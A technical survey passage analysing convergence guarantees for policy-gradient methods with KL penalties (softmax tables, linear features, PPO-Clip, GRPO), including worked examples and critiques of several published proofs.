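For softmax policies, a Łojasiewicz inequality holds if its constant may depend on the policy. For plain reward, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that if one action a* is best,

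‖∇J(θ)‖ ≥ π_θ(a*)·(J* − J(θ))

The factor π_θ(a*) makes the inequality non-uniform, meaning it weakens as the policy's probability of the best action falls. Mei and colleagues use a three-action example to show that no proof can remove this dependence. If the rewards are 5, 4 and 4 and the probabilities are 2ε, 1/2 − 2ε and 1/2, the gap exceeds 1/2 for small ε, while the gradient norm is at most 3ε.

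With exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, the inequality gives a gap of at most 5/(tc²) after t steps, where c is the lowest probability the policy has assigned to the best action during those steps. Mei and colleagues prove that c does not approach zero as t grows. If the policy starts uniform over K actions, c never falls below 1/K, so the gap is at most 5K²/t. For a single choice among 150,000 tokens, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 11 trillion steps. Mei and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order 1/t, so policy gradient without the KL penalty cannot converge at a faster rate.

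The KL penalty improves the rate because it makes J_β strongly concave in the probabilities. For one prompt with whole responses as actions, the argument takes three steps:

- Let z be the gradient of J_β with respect to the probabilities, minus the average of its entries. Strong concavity with constant β implies that the value gap is at most ‖z‖²/(2β).
- The gradient with respect to the logits is Hz, where H = diag(π_θ) − π_θπ_θᵀ is the matrix of derivatives of the softmax function.
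- The entries of z sum to zero, and for every such vector ‖Hz‖ is at least p_min‖z‖, where p_min is the smallest probability under π_θ.

Combining them gives

‖∇J_β(θ)‖² ≥ 2β p_min²·(J_β(π*) − J_β(π_θ))

Mei and colleagues proved this type of inequality for entropy regularisation, and Liu and colleagues extended it to other reference models and divergences. For tasks with many states, the constant in the inequality also depends on how often training visits each state compared with how often the optimal policy does.

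Since an exact gradient step of size 1/L raises J_β by at least ‖∇J_β‖²/(2L), each step removes at least a fraction βp_min²/L of the remaining gap. If c now stands for the smallest probability of any response during the run, then after t steps

J_β(π*) − J_β(π_θ) ≤ Δ exp(−βc²t/L)

where Δ is the initial gap. This is linear convergence. Mei and colleagues complete the proof by showing that c stays above zero when the gradients are exact.

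The constant in the exponent can be extremely small. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the bad response has probability 0.0004 at the optimum, so c is at most 0.0004. With one logit per response, L is about 0.16, and the theorem guarantees that the gap shrinks by a factor of e every 10 million steps. Near the optimum, this actually takes about 1,000 steps. The two differ because the curvature of J_β near the optimum is proportional to p_min, while the general inequality contains p_min².

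A smaller β makes the problem worse by shrinking c. In the same example, c is about 9e^(−1/β), so c² is about 10⁻⁸⁵ at β = 0.01. If every 1,000-token response is an action, c² is below 10⁻¹⁰³⁵⁰ for any β, because the smallest probability is at most the average over all those responses. Linear convergence then describes the eventual shape of the curve but gives no useful estimate of training time.

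The forward KL would keep the probabilities away from zero because it becomes infinite as the probability of any response goes to zero. A run whose objective never falls below its starting value therefore cannot approach such a policy. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that updates with clipping converge linearly from the reference model. However, the smoothness constant then contains ‖log π_θ‖∞, which is unbounded over the whole parameter space. For the reverse KL, their linear rate holds only from a starting point close enough to the optimum.

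### Convergence with sampled responses

Noise undermines the argument that the probabilities stay above a positive minimum. The reverse KL penalty never exceeds β‖log π_ref‖∞, even for a policy that always gives the same response. Unlucky samples can therefore push the logits into a region where the objective is almost flat and the noise is much larger than the gradient. With learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, the gradient still converges to zero with probability 1, but it can do so while the logits go to infinity, far from the optimum.

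For entropy regularisation, a two-phase algorithm handles this problem by using a different batch size in each phase. The first phase averages the gradient over a very large batch, which keeps the noisy run close to the path that exact gradients would follow. A small disturbance can grow along the path by a factor of up to about T₁, the number of updates in the phase, so the batch size must grow at least as fast as T₁ log T₁. The phase ends when the gap is below a threshold ε₀ that does not depend on the final target.

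Every policy with a gap below ε₀ is close enough to the optimum that its probabilities have a positive lower bound. The second phase starts once the gap is below ε₀, and uses a learning rate of about 1/(t + t₀) at its t-th update, for a fixed t₀. To reach a gap of ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs on the order of 1/(δε) updates, each with a batch of order log(1/ε)/(δε). For fixed δ, multiplying the number of updates by the batch size gives a sample complexity of Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies to the last iterate, which the general theorem for smooth objectives cannot cover.

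This rate holds only for very small targets. With one prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, ε₀ is below (β/(6 ln 2))²·e^(−4/β). That is about 0.001 at β = 1 and 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ at β = 0.1. For any target above ε₀, the first phase alone determines the cost, and its length is

T₁ = (6Δ/(δε₀))^(8L/(C ln 2))

Here C is 2β times the square of the smallest probability in a region around the optimum, and the radius of this region grows as δ shrinks. For two responses with rewards 1 and 0, β = 1, a uniform start and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives a T₁ with more than 10¹⁵ digits. Exact gradient ascent solves the same problem in a few dozen steps. The theorem establishes that the algorithm converges and how the computation it needs scales for tiny ε, but gives almost no information about how much computation a real run needs.

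Weissmann, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Almost sure convergence rates of stochastic gradient methods under gradient domination*, remove the growing batch from the local part of the analysis. They study inequalities of the form ‖∇J‖ ≥ c·(gap)ᵇ near the optimum, with b between 1/2 and 1. The gap after n steps shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/(4b−1)). The inequality for the penalised objective has b = 1/2, which gives a rate close to 1/n with any fixed batch size. If b = 1, as in the inequality for plain reward, the rate is only about n^(−1/3).

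Near the optimum, reaching a gap of ε with the penalty therefore takes roughly 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε². Weissmann and colleagues prove that a run that starts close enough to the optimum and takes small enough steps stays nearby with high probability, and the rate holds for the runs that do. Their result does not shorten the first phase, in which the policy gets that close.

### Scores linear in features

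The table gives every response its own logit, so what is learned about one response does not carry over to similar ones. A softmax linear policy shares its parameters θ across responses. It gives response y the score θ·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a fixed feature vector, and applies the softmax function to the scores. Theorists who study learning from human preferences often assume that the reward is also linear in these features, r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y). If the reference model belongs to the same family, with parameters θ_ref, then so does π*, with parameters θ* = θ_ref + w/β.

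The gradient now has a simple form:

∇J_β(θ) = βF(θ)(θ* − θ)

where F(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features under the policy, averaged over prompts. Let μ be its smallest eigenvalue, and suppose no feature vector is longer than B. The gradient norm is then at least βμ‖θ* − θ‖. The value gap is β KL(π_θ‖π*), which is at most (βB²/2)‖θ* − θ‖². Together these give

‖∇J_β(θ)‖² ≥ (2βμ²/B²)·(J_β(π*) − J_β(π_θ))

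This inequality matches the one for the table, with μ/B in place of the smallest probability, so the number of possible responses no longer matters. The smoothness constant L also no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward contributes at most B² to L, and the penalty contributes at most βB²(1 + 2B‖θ − θ_ref‖), which grows with the distance of the parameters from θ_ref.

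The improvement is limited because F's eigenvalues sum to at most B², so with d features, μ/B² is at most 1/d. For 4,096 features and B = 1, μ² is at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. μ can also be far smaller than this bound, because the covariance goes to zero as the policy puts nearly all its probability on one response to each prompt. A small β pushes the optimal policy towards such a distribution, so convergence can still be slow with linear features when β is small.

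If the reward is not linear in the features, gradient ascent can also converge to a local maximum that is not the global one. Suppose three responses have a single feature, equal to −1, 0 and 1, and rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9. The reference is uniform, β = 0.1, and the policy has one parameter θ. J_β has a local maximum of 0.79 near θ = 9, where the policy almost always gives the third response. The global maximum is 0.89, near θ = −10, where the policy almost always gives the first response. Between the two maxima, the policy often gives the middle response, which has zero reward. Exact gradient ascent from θ = 2 moves towards the lower maximum despite the KL penalty.

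In a table, each response has its own logit, so the only point with zero gradient and finite logits is the optimum. In the three-response example, by contrast, no value of θ produces the optimal policy, which gives the first response 73% of the time and the third 27%, because raising the score of one of these responses lowers the score of the other.

### Where the proofs fail for a neural network

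A transformer, the standard network design for language models, computes its logits from weights that all prompts and partial responses share. This sharing affects the smoothness constant even when the logits are linear in fixed features. In the table, each token's contribution to the curvature falls in a different row, but with shared weights the contributions add up. If the features of each token have length at most B, the same calculation as before bounds the curvature of the expected reward by B² times the number of tokens. For the running example with B = 1, this bound is 1,000, which is much larger than 1/2 but far below 8 billion.

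Learned features create a more serious problem, because there may be no finite L. Suppose a logit is the product ab of two weights. The second derivative of the expected reward with respect to a is b² times its second derivative with respect to the logit. Doubling b and halving a leaves the policy unchanged but quadruples the second derivative with respect to a, and repeating the change increases it without bound. Transformers contain many such products, including those between the query and key weights in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one.

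The variance bound fails for the same reason. Its proof requires the gradient of log π_θ to be bounded, but the derivative of the logit with respect to a is b, which is unbounded. Both bounds can still hold within a bounded region of weights, but a proof must then show that training stays inside it. Weight decay or a cap on the size of the weights could help keep it there, but either would change the algorithm that the theorem describes.

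The Łojasiewicz inequality needs more than bounded weights. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is the gradient with respect to the logits multiplied by a matrix of how each weight affects each logit. In the table proof, this matrix is the identity, so a non-zero gradient in the logits always changes the parameters. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so the matrix sends some non-zero gradients to zero. When this happens, the weights stop changing even though better policies exist, as in the example with three responses.

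For a network, the O(1/√T) bound on the gradient still holds if the weights stay in a region where L and σ² are known. A bound on the value gap requires a further assumption about how the weights affect the logits, and the KL penalty does not guarantee that this assumption holds.

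## PPO with clipping and a KL penalty

The guarantees so far apply to gradient ascent that uses each batch for only one update. PPO-Clip and GRPO can take several steps on the same batch, and after the first step they no longer follow the exact gradient of J_β. Liu and colleagues prove that a version of PPO-Clip with a fixed reference model still converges, but their guarantee depends on the direction of the KL penalty.

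Their algorithm is idealised in that the policy is a softmax table and every gradient is exact. Each step averages over all possible responses, using their true probabilities and advantages, so there is no sampling noise.

### Two nested loops

At the start of outer loop n, the algorithm freezes a copy π_n of the current policy and computes the advantage A of every response under it. An inner loop then takes K gradient steps on a surrogate objective. For one prompt with whole responses as actions, the surrogate is

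Σ_y π_n(y)·min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−c, 1+c)·A) − β·D(π_θ, π_ref)

where ρ = π_θ(y)/π_n(y), c is the clipping range and D is either the forward or the reverse KL. The policy after K steps becomes π_{n+1}, and the next outer loop begins. The frozen copy changes with every outer loop, while the reference model never does.

Clipping affects only the reward part of the surrogate. The penalty is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO. If tokens are the actions, the advantages that Liu and colleagues use also include penalties on later tokens, whereas GRPO computes advantages from rewards alone.

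### Clipping as an error in the gradient

At the first inner step ρ = 1 for every response, so no response is outside the clipping range and the surrogate's gradient equals ∇J_β(θ_n). For later steps, the proof writes the direction as

g = ∇J_β(θ_n) + X + Y + Z

X removes the contributions of responses whose ratio is outside the clipping range. Y is the change in the other reward terms as the probabilities change, and Z is the change in the penalty's gradient. All three are zero at the first step, and each is at most a constant times d, the distance the parameters have moved since the outer loop began.

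Clipping switches on abruptly, so bounding X takes an extra step. Moving the parameters of a softmax table by d changes any log-probability by at most √2·d. A response can leave the clipping range only if |log ρ| reaches log(1+c) or |log(1−c)|. The on-off indicator of clipping is therefore at most |log ρ| divided by the threshold, which is at most proportional to d.

For one prompt and advantages between −1 and 1, the constants are as follows, where M is the largest value of |log(π_n(y)/π_ref(y))| over all responses:

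| Error | Bound per unit of distance | At c = 0.2 and β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| X, clipping | √2·(1/log(1+c) + 1/\|log(1−c)\|) | 14.1 |
| Y, moving probabilities | 3 | 3 |
| Z, forward KL | β | 0.1 |
| Z, reverse KL | β(2 + 3M) | 0.2 + 0.3M |

Let E be the sum of the constants for X, Y and Z, and S the sum of the learning rates in one inner loop. If S is at most 1/(8E), no inner direction is longer than twice the true gradient. The distance d is then at most 2S‖∇J_β‖, so the error is at most a quarter of the true gradient's length. The inner loop moves the parameters at least 0.75·S‖∇J_β‖ in the direction of the true gradient, and at most 1.25·S‖∇J_β‖ in total. If S is also at most 1/(4L), curvature cancels less than a third of the first-order gain, and each outer loop raises J_β by at least (S/2)‖∇J_β(θ_n)‖².

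An exact gradient step gives the same kind of guarantee. The bound depends on S but not on K, so ten small steps on a batch give the same guarantee as one step ten times larger. Reuse can therefore make up for a small learning rate, but the theorem shows no other benefit. It could hardly show one, since reuse is mainly meant to save samples and this algorithm doesn't use any.

The condition on S also prevents the clipping that the theorem is meant to explain. At c = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the forward-KL condition limits S to 0.0073. An inner loop can then change a response's probability by at most about 4%, so every ratio stays within the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. With the reverse KL, the ratios stay between 0.84 and 1.19 for any β. X is therefore zero, and the algorithm behaves like PPO without clipping. A narrower clipping range shrinks the permitted steps further, because the constant for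 X rises to 141 at c = 0.02.

### Forward KL: linear convergence from the reference model

When training starts from π_ref, the gains over N outer loops add up to at most the initial gap Δ. The smallest squared gradient norm is therefore at most 2Δ/(NS), which is the same 1/N rate as exact gradient ascent.

A bound on the value gap also requires probabilities that stay away from zero, which the forward KL guarantees because J_β never falls below its starting value. With p_ref for the smallest probability under the reference model and p_min for the smallest that the policy reaches, Liu and colleagues obtain, for one prompt,

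J_β(π*) − J_β(π_n) ≤ Δ exp(−β·S·p_ref·p_min²·(n−1))

The factor p_min² comes from the softmax function, as it did for plain gradient ascent. The factor p_ref is new, and appears because the forward KL curves only weakly in the probability of a response that the reference model rarely gives. Its second derivative with respect to π(y) is π_ref(y)/π(y)², which can be as small as π_ref(y). With many prompts, the exponent also contains the probability of the rarest prompt.

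Suppose p_ref and p_min are both 10⁻⁸, so the factor p_ref·p_min² in the exponent is 10⁻²⁴. With β = 0.1 and S = 0.0073, the theorem guarantees only that the gap shrinks by a factor of e every 10²⁷ or so outer loops. The guarantee is even weaker for the forward KL, because S cannot exceed 1/(4L) and L grows as 1/p_ref. For a choice among 150,000 tokens and an initial expected reward of 0.1, S is at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which raises the figure to about 7 × 10³⁴ loops. If the actions are whole responses of 1,000 tokens, p_ref·p_min² is below 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁰⁰.

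The proof also doesn't guarantee that p_min is as large as 10⁻⁸. If a response has reference probability 10⁻⁸, shrinking its probability by a factor of k adds only 10⁻⁸ log k to the forward KL, so the penalty has little effect until the probability is extremely small. In the token example, the proof's lower bound on p_min is about 10^(−900,000,000).

The guaranteed rate can be very loose even when no probability is tiny. In the two-response example, with reference probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and β = 0.1, p_min is 0.089 and S can be 0.0029. The theorem then guarantees that the error shrinks by a factor of e every 4.3 million outer loops, while near the optimum the algorithm needs only about 1,200 for the same reduction.

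The forward KL also changes which policy is optimal. In this example, the best policy under the forward KL still gives the bad response 8.9% of the time, compared with 0.04% under the reverse KL. For rewards between 0 and 1, the forward-KL optimum never divides a response's reference probability by more than 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at β = 0.1, while the reverse-KL optimum can divide it by up to e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at the same β. The global linear rate therefore applies to a different objective from the one most language-model training uses.

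### Reverse KL: a limit without a rate

For the usual penalty, Liu and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that the gradient norm tends to zero as the number of outer loops grows, but they give no rate. A 1/√N rate for the norm would follow if S had a positive lower bound, but the permitted S depends on M, which can grow without limit as some response's probability approaches zero. The proof shows only that the values of S sum to infinity.

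The inequalities in the proof imply a slower rate, which the paper does not state. Let Σ be the sum of S over the first N outer loops. The total distance moved is at most of order √Σ, and M grows no faster than that distance. Each S is therefore at least of order 1/√Σ, so Σ grows at least as fast as N^(2/3). Since the smallest squared gradient norm is at most 2Δ/Σ, it falls at least as fast as N^(−2/3), and the norm falls at least as fast as N^(−1/3).

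Neither statement shows that the policy approaches the optimum, because under the reverse KL a rising J_β does not keep probabilities away from zero. For exact gradient ascent with entropy regularisation, Mei and colleagues solved this problem by following each logit separately. That argument fails here because the error bound applies to the whole gradient vector, not to each entry. When a response has a very small probability, its entry in the true gradient is also very small, and an error a quarter of the vector's length can easily reverse that entry's sign. The algorithm might then keep lowering a logit it should raise.

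Liu and colleagues therefore prove linear convergence only when the initial policy has a higher J_β than every policy that gives some response zero probability. A rising J_β then keeps the probabilities positive, and the gap shrinks as exp(−β·S·p_min²·n). The rate no longer contains the factor p_ref because the second derivative of the reverse KL with respect to each probability is at least 1.

For one prompt, the start must be within −β log(1−m) of the maximum to lie in this region, where m is the smallest probability under π*. This margin is roughly βm when m is small. In the two-response example at β = 0.5, the margin is 0.30 and the reference model's gap is 0.15, so training can start from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.00004 and the gap is 0.67, so the reference model is outside the region. With 150,000 possible tokens, m is at most 1/150,000 and the margin at β = 0.1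 is below 0.000001, so the linear rate applies only once training has almost reached the maximum.

### Convergence proofs without a reference penalty

Other analyses of PPO-Clip allow neural networks or sampled data, but they maximise expected reward without a penalty for leaving a reference model.

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, bound the gap in expected reward itself. They rewrite the clipped objective as a hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers, with the sign of each response's advantage as the class label. They prove that a tabular policy with exact advantages converges to the best policy, but give no rate. For a neural network policy, they prove that the best of T iterates has a gap of order 1/√T, and that the clipping range affects only the constant.

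The neural algorithm differs a lot from ordinary PPO. It first computes a target policy by mirror descent, which multiplies probabilities by exponential factors, and then fits a very wide two-layer network to that target by regression. The regression samples actions uniformly, which for a language model would mean training on random tokens.

Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, use ordinary gradient steps and split the clipped direction into the true gradient plus X and Y. They prove that the squared gradient norm repeatedly falls to a level proportional to the bias in the estimated advantages and sampling. Their main condition is that each action's probability is a smooth function of the parameters, with a single smoothness constant for the whole parameter space. They say that a policy whose logit is a product of two weights meets this condition, but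 it does not, because rescaling the weights can make the second derivative arbitrarily large. The theorem therefore does not cover transformers without further restrictions on the weights.

Sampling makes reuse harder to analyse. After the first step on a batch, the parameters depend on that batch, so its average gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) handle this in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* for an algorithm that, like PPO code, reshuffles each batch and passes over it several times. With exact gradients and a well-chosen number of inner steps, their bound on the squared gradient norm falls as N^(−2/3) after N outer loops. Liu and colleagues get 1/N for the forward KL because they bound the error relative to the current gradient, which shrinks during training, while Döring and colleagues use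 the largest gradient that could occur.

With sampled data, the bound of Döring and colleagues falls as N^(−1/2) until it reaches a floor. The floor is the sum of 12σ²/B, where B is the number of transitions in a batch, and a term for biased advantage estimates. Larger batches reduce the first term, but more outer loops do not lower the floor. Unlike standard PPO, their version clips the ratio on both sides regardless of the advantage's sign. They call their constants "huge" and consider it plausible that the analysis could include a KL penalty.

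*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic to the analysis, the second network that PPO trains to estimate advantages. Policy updates change the values that the critic has to learn, and the critic's errors bias the policy updates. If the critic learns fast enough relative to the policy and batches grow during longer runs, the average squared gradient norm falls as T^(−2/5). Reducing it to ε takes on the order of ε^(−7/2) fresh samples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with ε^(−2) for REINFORCE. At these rates, making ε ten times smaller requires about 3,200 times as many samples for PPO and 100 times as many for REINFORCE. These are upper bounds, so they do not show that PPO is slower.

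Reused batches, policy drift and clipping also add error terms to this bound. The drift and clipping terms are proportional to κ, a cap on the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. For 1,000-token responses and c = 0.2, the factor multiplying κ is about 1,060 for drift and 36 for clipping. The term for reused batches contains 1/p_min², which is 10¹⁶ if the smallest probability is 10⁻⁸. In the general theorem, this term starts to shrink only when the batch is larger than a quarter of the number of possible responses. A tabular version uses the number of states and actions instead, but for text the states are partial responses, which also grow exponentially in number with length.

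Su and colleagues assume that no probability ever falls below p_min. Liu and colleagues could not prove this property for the reverse KL.

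## Convergence theorems stated for GRPO

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the average direction of GRPO's update, so proofs for REINFORCE do not apply directly. Published theorems for GRPO either drop the division, assume that it does no harm, or cover a setting in which it helps.

### What the normalised update estimates

If the optimiser takes one step per batch, clipping has no effect. In that case, and without GRPO's division by response length, subtracting the group's mean reward only multiplies the expected gradient by (G−1)/G, where G is the number of responses in the group. This factor arises because the mean includes each response's own reward.

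To see what the division does, let rewards be 0 or 1, let p be the probability of a correct response to a prompt, and let k be the number of correct responses in the group. Each correct response has advantage √((G−k)/k), and each wrong one has −√(k/(G−k)). If all the rewards are equal, the group contributes nothing. Averaged over possible groups, the update for the prompt is w∇p, where

w = E[√(k(G−k))] / (G·p(1−p))

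REINFORCE has w = 1 for every prompt. GRPO gives more weight to prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves, but w cannot exceed √(G−1):

| Probability correct | w for G = 8 | w for G = 64 | w for very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2.61 | 6.74 | 10.05 |

For very large groups, w approaches 1/√(p(1−p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p). GRPO then maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the average of p. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) credits this observation to Davis and Recht.

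The division does not rescale the KL penalty, so on each prompt it acts like dividing β by w. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the maximiser of J_β gives the good response 45% of the time. With groups of 8, the average GRPO update is zero only when the policy gives the good response 93% of the time, and with very large groups the update pushes that share towards 100%. GRPO therefore does not converge to the maximum of J_β here.

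When rewards take more than two values, the standard deviation is no longer a function of the mean, and for large groups the expected update is generally not the gradient of any objective.

### An O(1/√T) bound with a KL penalty

Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, study models that take images and text as input and can call tools. The reward is a weighted sum of K components, such as correct formatting and answer accuracy. They assume that the objective J, which includes the KL penalty, is L-smooth. They also assume that the gradient estimate is unbiased, with variance at most V/G, where V = σ_base² + Kσ_comp² combines sampling noise with noise from the reward components. For α = 1/(L√T), they bound the average squared gradient norm by

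2LΔ/√T + LV/(G√T) + 2βR²/√T

where R is the largest possible reward. These are the assumptions of the general theorem for stochastic gradient ascent, whose bound before choosing α is 2Δ/(αT) + LαV/G. Putting in the same α gives a different result:

| Source of the term | Bound from the general theorem | Published bound |
|---|---|---|
| Initial gap | 2LΔ/√T | 2LΔ/√T |
| Sampling noise | V/(G√T) | LV/(G√T) |
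| KL penalty | none | 2βR²/√T |

The extra L in the noise term enters in the last line of the published proof, where σ² is used with a second meaning. The extra L can make the bound false. For example, if J(θ) = −Lθ²/2 and the algorithm starts at the maximum, noise keeps the average squared gradient near V/(2G√T). This is larger than the published noise term whenever L is below 1/2, and if β is small enough, the bound is still too low with the KL term included. L can be this small. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, it is about 0.08.

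The proof does not derive the separate KL term. The term first appears when Adams and colleagues sum the inequalities for all T steps, although none of those inequalities contains it. J already includes the penalty, so the penalty already affects Δ, L and the gradient. Because the extra term is positive, it can only loosen the bound.

They motivate the term by stating that the penalty's gradient has norm at most βR, and the main text cites Pinsker's inequality for this. But that inequality bounds the distance between two distributions by their KL divergence, and doesn't limit how fast the divergence changes with the parameters. The appendix relies instead on bounded log-probabilities, which could give a bound in terms of those log-probabilities but not the reward. The statement is also false in simple cases. If R = 1, the reference model gives the good response a probability of one in a million,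 and the policy gives it 1/2, then the penalty's derivative with respect to the log-odds is 3.45β, which exceeds the claimed bound of β.

Adams and colleagues remark that a larger β "increases the convergence floor", but their formula has no floor, since all three terms go to zero as T grows. Their measurements do not support the remark either, because the gradient norm at convergence falls from 0.041 at β = 0.001 to 0.003 at β = 0.5.

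The most important assumption is that the gradient estimate is unbiased, and GRPO does not satisfy it here. Adams and colleagues define J as GRPO's clipped objective. Taken literally, this objective reduces to −β KL when responses come from the current policy, because the advantages in each group sum to zero, and the best policy is then the reference model. If J is instead the penalised expected reward, dividing by the standard deviation biases the estimate. With large groups, the estimate is generally biased for every other objective too, because a composite reward usually takes more than two values. Without the division, and with one update per batch, the corrected bound does hold for J_β, apart from a small rescaling of β.

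The claim that more reward components slow convergence is also weakly supported. The variance bound assumes linear growth in K, the number of components, but the appendix calculation meant to justify it gives K². Dividing by the standard deviation makes the mean squared advantage in a group equal to 1 for any K, so the advantages do not grow with K.

In a synthetic environment, Adams and colleagues fit the gradient norm to a power of the number of updates, T, and find exponents between −0.479 and −0.498, which they take as confirmation of a predicted −0.5. But their theorem bounds the squared norm at order T^(−1/2), so it guarantees only T^(−1/4) for the norm. The measured decay is consistent with this upper bound but does not test it.

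### Related theorems without the penalty

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, reward each response for its similarity to the others in its group. They prove an O(1/√T) bound without a KL penalty. They explicitly assume that the scaling factor, one over the group's standard deviation, is independent of the gradient's direction, which makes the expected update a positive multiple of the true gradient.

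Ichihara and colleagues describe this assumption as an approximation for infinitely large groups. That is right for a single prompt, because the standard deviation converges to a constant as the group grows. But the constant differs between prompts, so the combined update can still point in the wrong direction. Their analysis of Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, does not need the assumption.

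Pang, Luo and Jin (2025), in *TIC-GRPO*, also omit the division and the KL penalty, but allow several updates before refreshing the old policy. Their algorithm weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, capped from above. GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token.

Let H be the maximum response length, N the number of outer loops and B the number of prompts per batch. The bound for the whole-response ratio is of order H/N + H√((1/B + 1/G)/N). With capped token ratios, the second term has H^(3/2) in place of H, which makes it about 32 times larger for 1,000-token responses. The term is smaller for the whole-response ratio because the log-probability gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated under the current policy, so their squared sum grows in proportion to H. The proof can use this fact because a whole-response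 ratio allows a switch from the old policy to the current one. With token ratios, the proof has to allow for growth as H².

The theorem requires fresh responses from the old policy at every inner update. This avoids the bias from reusing a batch, but it requires generating more responses, which reuse is meant to avoid. Pang and colleagues also assume that the gradient of each token's log-probability changes at a bounded rate over the whole parameter space. This assumption fails when a logit is a product of two weights, as in a transformer.

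An appendix to *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses PPO and two reward models to train a model to repair software, states a theorem of similar form. For batches of size B, it bounds the smallest expected squared gradient norm by O(1/√T + σ²/B). The second term does not shrink with more updates. Such a floor is plausible, since the training code passes over each batch four times, and Döring and colleagues derive a similar floor for reused batches. But the proof is a single sentence that refers to the 2017 PPO paper, which contains no convergence theorem.

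*Extending Group Relative Policy Optimization to Continuous Control* (2025) adapts GRPO to robots and states that the parameters converge to a stationary point, but gives no convergence rate. The theorem assumes bounded gradients and learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. It does not assume that the gradient estimates are unbiased.

### Division by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size

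In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain why dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards might speed up training. With rewards of 0 or 1, the expected reward on a prompt is p, and its variance is p(1−p). As the score of the correct response rises, p follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. For a softmax linear policy, they prove that p has a gradient of norm at most 2Xp(1−p) and curvature at most 4X²p(1−p), where X bounds the size of a prompt's feature matrix. Low reward variance therefore means low curvature, which makes a larger step safe.

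Dividing by the variance can make a step long enough to move from the flat part of the curve to the part that bends. Let s = √(p(1−p)) be the standard deviation. Ge and colleagues show that the curvature is at most 2.5X²s within a distance s/X of the current parameters. A GRPO step with α = 2/(5X²) stays within that distance, and dividing by s matches the step to this curvature bound.

Each GRPO step on a prompt then raises p by at least ‖∇p‖²/(5X²s). A REINFORCE step with α = 1/X² raises it by at least ‖∇p‖²/(2X²). GRPO's guaranteed gain is larger when s is below 0.4, which means p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. At p = 0.5, it is 20% smaller than REINFORCE's.

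For n prompts and an initial success probability p₀ on the prompt in question, the smallest expected squared gradient norm for that prompt is at most

(2n(1−p₀)X²/T)·C

REINFORCE has C = 1, and GRPO has C equal to 2.5 times the average of an upper bound on s during the run. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- there is no KL penalty;
- each update uses the exact gradient and exact standard deviation for one randomly chosen prompt;
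- each prompt has exactly one correct response;
- the feature vectors of different prompts are orthogonal.

The O(1/T) rate comes from the exact gradients, since the general theorem also gives 1/T when there is no noise. Orthogonality prevents the noise that choosing prompts at random would normally add, because an update on one prompt leaves the responses to every other prompt unchanged. Training therefore amounts to n separate problems, each getting one in n updates on average. Orthogonality requires at least as many features as prompts, so a model with 4,096 features could have at most 4,096 prompts.

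The inequalities for the gradient and curvature hold with the same constants for any set of correct responses, not just a single one. Adding the KL penalty is harder because, when p is close to zero, the reward variance nearly vanishes, but the penalty can still have substantial curvature as probability moves between wrong responses. The standard deviation of the reward does not measure that curvature.

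A bound on the gradient also doesn't show the main benefit of dividing by the standard deviation, which is faster improvement when the policy rarely succeeds. In the two-response example without a penalty, exact gradient ascent with small steps needs about 10,000/α updates to raise p from 0.0001 to 0.5. Dividing by the exact standard deviation reduces this to 200/α. With groups of 8, however, w is at most √7, so following the average update takes at least 3,800/α. Most of the theoretical gain is lost because a group of 8 rarely contains a correct response when p is small.

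Gradients for different prompts do not stay orthogonal in real training, so Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, which samples prompts with probability proportional to s. This sampling cancels the division by s on average, so the expected update is a positive multiple of the full gradient. With α proportional to 1/√T, IS-GRPO and REINFORCE both have O(1/√T) bounds without the orthogonality condition. The initial-gap term in the IS-GRPO bound is smaller by a factor of twice the average bound on s, but the noise term is not always smaller. The proof still requires exact gradients for the chosen prompt. The paper gives no guarantee for ordinary GRPO without orthogonality.

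### How large a group should be

Zhou and colleagues allow for sampling noise in both prompts and responses. Their main analysis omits the division, clipping and the KL penalty, and uses the mean reward of the other responses in the group as the baseline. The gradient estimate for a prompt is then the average, over all pairs of responses i and j in the group, of

½(∇log π_θ(y_i) − ∇log π_θ(y_j))·(r_i − r_j)

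Statisticians call an average of this kind over pairs a U-statistic, and a standard decomposition splits its error into two uncorrelated parts. One is the error that would remain if the optimiser knew the prompt's true expected reward and used it as the baseline. The other comes from estimating that baseline, and shrinks faster as the group grows. With B prompts per batch, the mean squared error of the gradient is

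c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²)

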